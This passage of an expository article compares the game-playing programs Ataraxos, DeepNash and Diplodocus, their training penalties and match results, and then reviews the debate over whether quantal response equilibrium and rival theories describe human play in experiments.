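| Ataraxos for Barrage, with search | Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The program's 26–21 win could be luck, since it would win by at least that margin more than a quarter of the time against an equal player.

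The final training run for Ataraxos used 16 H100 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, which costs less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. DeepNash also needed over 30 times as many self-play games as Ataraxos. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, the DeepNash code no longer works.

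### What a win rate says about exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a perfect opponent could gain against a strategy, so matches against people don't measure it. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock wins every game against a person who always plays scissors, although no strategy is more exploitable. An equilibrium strategy wins only a third of its games against the same person. In Stratego, a good strategy does beat people, because they make mistakes that lose them games whatever the program does, but its win rate still doesn't show how exploitable it is.

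A match can give a lower bound on a strategy's exploitability. If people average a positive payoff against a fixed strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game, a best response must earn at least as much. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game, so his series gives no useful lower bound for the program, and no match can give an upper bound. Perolat and colleagues write that DeepNash converged to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but they describe computing a best response in Stratego as intractable. Every strategy is an approximate equilibrium if the allowed error is large enough, and without a best response nobody knows how large DeepNash's error is.

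The series against Niemeijer was a more serious test for weaknesses than the Gravon games. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. He still had little success. But people can exploit only the weaknesses they notice, and 20 games is not many for finding a subtle one.

Results against weak opponents are even less informative. DeepNash won between 97.9 and 100 percent of its games against five older Stratego programs, and Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 percent against the same five, but their records against the best human players differ much more.

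### Whether the penalty made the difference

Sokota and colleagues removed parts of their training method one at a time without retuning the rest. In runs with three random seeds each, performance changed materially when they stopped reducing the learning rate, stopped reducing the penalty strength, or trained on all moves instead of only those with large estimated advantages. These runs test the penalty's schedule, but none removed the penalty, so they do not show how Ataraxos would play without one.

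The search allows a more direct test because researchers can switch off each of its two penalties separately. Sokota and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64 percent.

| Search | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, trained policy only | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Both penalties | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| No penalty on divergence from the anchor | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
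| No penalty on divergence from the trained policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

Removing the payoff perturbation made the program 44 points weaker, though the intervals with and without it overlap. Removing the penalty on movement made the program much weaker than it was with no search at all, because the search then chose whatever worked best against the network's own play, and other opponents play differently.

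Good match results may also come from other parts of a training method. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The paper reports that a moving average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, and that training only on the moves with the highest advantages halved the computation per iteration. Ataraxos uses both techniques.

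### Diplodocus and a human anchor

The shift that a penalty causes can be useful in games that reward cooperation, as it can in preference training. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and usually need one another's support to advance. In the version without messages, players can communicate only through their moves. A program that learns by playing copies of itself may settle on conventions that people do not follow. DORA, an earlier program trained this way, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game against opponents other than copies of itself.

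In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a fixed anchor that imitates human moves, and the perturbed equilibrium serves as a model of how people play.

Their program, Diplodocus, plans each move by assuming that every player's penalty strength is drawn at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but it chooses its own move with a strength of 0.0001. Suppose people play two moves equally often, but one gives a player an expected share of the score that is 0.01 higher. A player with strength 0.1 chooses the better move only about 1.1 times as often as the other, one with strength 0.01 chooses it 2.7 times as often, and one with strength 0.0001 almost always chooses it. Diplodocus therefore responds almost optimally to a population of more or less human-like players. On the first turn it uses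 a strength of 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and closer to human ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the last iterate of their planning method converges with probability one to the perturbed equilibrium, even though each player sees only the other's sampled actions. The proof does not cover seven-player games.

Four programs played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The scores in a game sum to 100 percent, so the average score is 14.3 percent.

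| Program | Trained with | Average score | Rank by Elo, of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human anchor, strengths 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human anchor, strengths 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | No human data, no penalty | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins of error are one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that they are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

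Matches between programs gave a more precise comparison, with standard errors of one point. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent against a mixed population of programs, while a program that started from the human imitation but trained without a penalty scored 15 percent. This comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect than anything in the Stratego experiments, although the unpenalized program also used a different rule for finding equilibria from the one Diplodocus used. During training, the programs without a penalty became steadily worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted them well.

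### Fitting the logit equilibrium to experiments

Diplodocus needed thousands of human games to learn its anchor. The logit quantal response equilibrium is a simpler model of human play, with a uniform anchor and a single unknown number, the temperature μ. McKelvey and Palfrey tested it in 1995 on several published experiments, choosing for each the temperature that made the observed choices most probable. Many later studies did the same for auctions, bargaining, coordination games and others. The model often fit well, and usually much better than the Nash equilibrium.

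Some of this success is automatic, because the logit model approaches the Nash equilibrium as μ falls to zero, and a researcher who can choose μ can therefore always fit the data at least as well as the equilibrium does. McKelvey and Palfrey themselves reported that the best-fitting temperature changed as the players gained experience.

One game from their paper shows that a good fit can mean little. The table gives the first player's payoffs, and the second player's are their negatives.

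| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is A3 against B3. At a logit equilibrium, the first player's probabilities are:

| Temperature μ | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.023 | 0.817 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.416 | 0.075 | 0.509 |

A2 is a poor choice whenever the opponent might play B2, so any sensible theory predicts that people will rarely use it. The model can then match almost any division between A1 and A3, as long as A3 is more common. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use this game to argue that researchers should first work out which outcomes a model could not match.

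### Why unrestricted errors fit everything

Their main result, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008, is more general. The original quantal response model adds a random error to the payoff of each action, and the player chooses the action with the highest total. If the errors are independent and have the same extreme-value distribution, the result is the logit formula. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors may have different distributions for different actions, the model can exactly match any behaviour in any finite game, provided every action has positive probability. The same holds if the errors have the same distribution but may depend on one another.

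*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example in which a player chooses between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 2. The second payoff has no error, while the error on the first is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. The player then chooses the worse action 90 percent of the time.

Payoff perturbations can also fit any observed behaviour x if the researcher may choose the anchor r. By the logit formula, setting r(a) ∝ x(a)exp(−q(a)/μ), where q(a) is the payoff of action a, gives a perfect fit at any μ. A perturbed equilibrium makes a testable prediction only if the anchor comes from something other than the data being explained, as in the logit model, where the anchor is uniform.

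### The reply

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of the objection by restricting the choice probabilities instead of the errors. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs. An action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and actions with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often than those with lower ones.

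They apply these rules to a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player wins X on Up and Left, wins 1 on Down and Right, and otherwise loses 1. The column player loses 1 when the row player wins and wins 1 otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium the row player chooses Up half the time whatever X is, because that makes the column player indifferent between Left and Right.

The regular model predicts instead that the row player chooses Up more often as X rises. Several laboratory experiments on games of this kind found this effect. For X = 9, the model also requires the probability of Up to be at least 1/2 and the probability of Left to be between 1/6 and 1/2. Only 16.7 percent of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy both conditions, so the model could easily have failed.

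Haile and colleagues accept that these rules have testable consequences, but note that predicting across games also requires assuming that the errors stay the same when the payoffs change. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. In the traveler's dilemma, where the logit equilibrium can lie near the top of the range of choices while the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom, the same set of errors explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. In first-price auctions, a formal test by Goeree and colleagues rejected a fixed distribution of errors, and another study found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games.

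Payoff size is one likely reason. If all payoffs grow tenfold and μ stays the same, the logit model predicts that people will make far fewer mistakes. But in an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt, choices remained just as variable when payoffs grew from a few dollars to several hundred. A rule that bases choice probabilities on payoff ratios fitted those choices better than the logit model did.

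### Rival theories of play in 2×2 games

Other theories also predict that people deviate from the Nash equilibrium. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*, compared five of them on new experiments with twelve games, each of which has two actions per player and an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Six of the games had payoffs with a constant sum. Besides the Nash and quantal response equilibria, they tested three concepts:

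- In an action-sampling equilibrium, each player best responds to a small sample of the opponent's past actions.
- In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player tries every action a few times and picks the one that earned more.
- In an impulse balance equilibrium, each player feels a pull towards an action whenever it would have paid more, and the pulls in the two directions cancel on average. Losses count double.

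The lopsided matching pennies game with X = 9 shows how these theories differ. The last column gives the temperatures at which a logit equilibrium would make the same prediction, if the players' temperatures could differ.

| Theory | Probability of Up | Probability of Left | Temperatures (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.167 | Limit at 0 |
| Logit equilibrium, μ = 0.3 | 0.615 | 0.178 | 0.3, 0.3 |
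| Logit equilibrium, μ = 1 | 0.759 | 0.262 | 1, 1 |
| Action-sampling, samples of seven | 0.609 | 0.272 | 2.9, 0.44 |
| Impulse balance | 0.691 | 0.309 | 2.1, 0.95 |

The alternatives all deviate from the Nash equilibrium in the same directions and lie inside the region that the regular model allows. Data from a single game therefore cannot distinguish the theories if each player may have a separate temperature. Comparing the theories requires fitting one set of parameters across many games.

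Selten and Chmura (2005), a working-paper version of the study, compared four theories and ranked impulse balance first, followed by action-sampling with samples of seven, quantal response and Nash. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) reanalysed the published study's data and found computational errors. After correcting the errors, they concluded that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and that the other four theories perform about equally well. They also attributed part of the success of impulse balance in other experiments to its double weight on losses. When they added loss aversion to the other three theories, each fitted better than impulse balance.

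Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) acknowledged the errors in a reply but, after extending the comparison to earlier experiments, still concluded that both sampling theories outperform quantal response. The two sides agree that people do not play the Nash equilibrium in these games, but disagree about whether an entropy penalty best describes how people do play.

The quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players correctly predict one another's choice probabilities. Friedman (2019) asked people in experiments about their beliefs and found systematic biases that differed by player role, even though everyone saw and played the same games. Players with more lopsided payoffs appeared to reason with more sophistication. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, relax the model by letting people differ in how strongly they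 respond to payoffs, much as Diplodocus assumes a mixture of penalty strengths, and by letting players underestimate how responsive others are.
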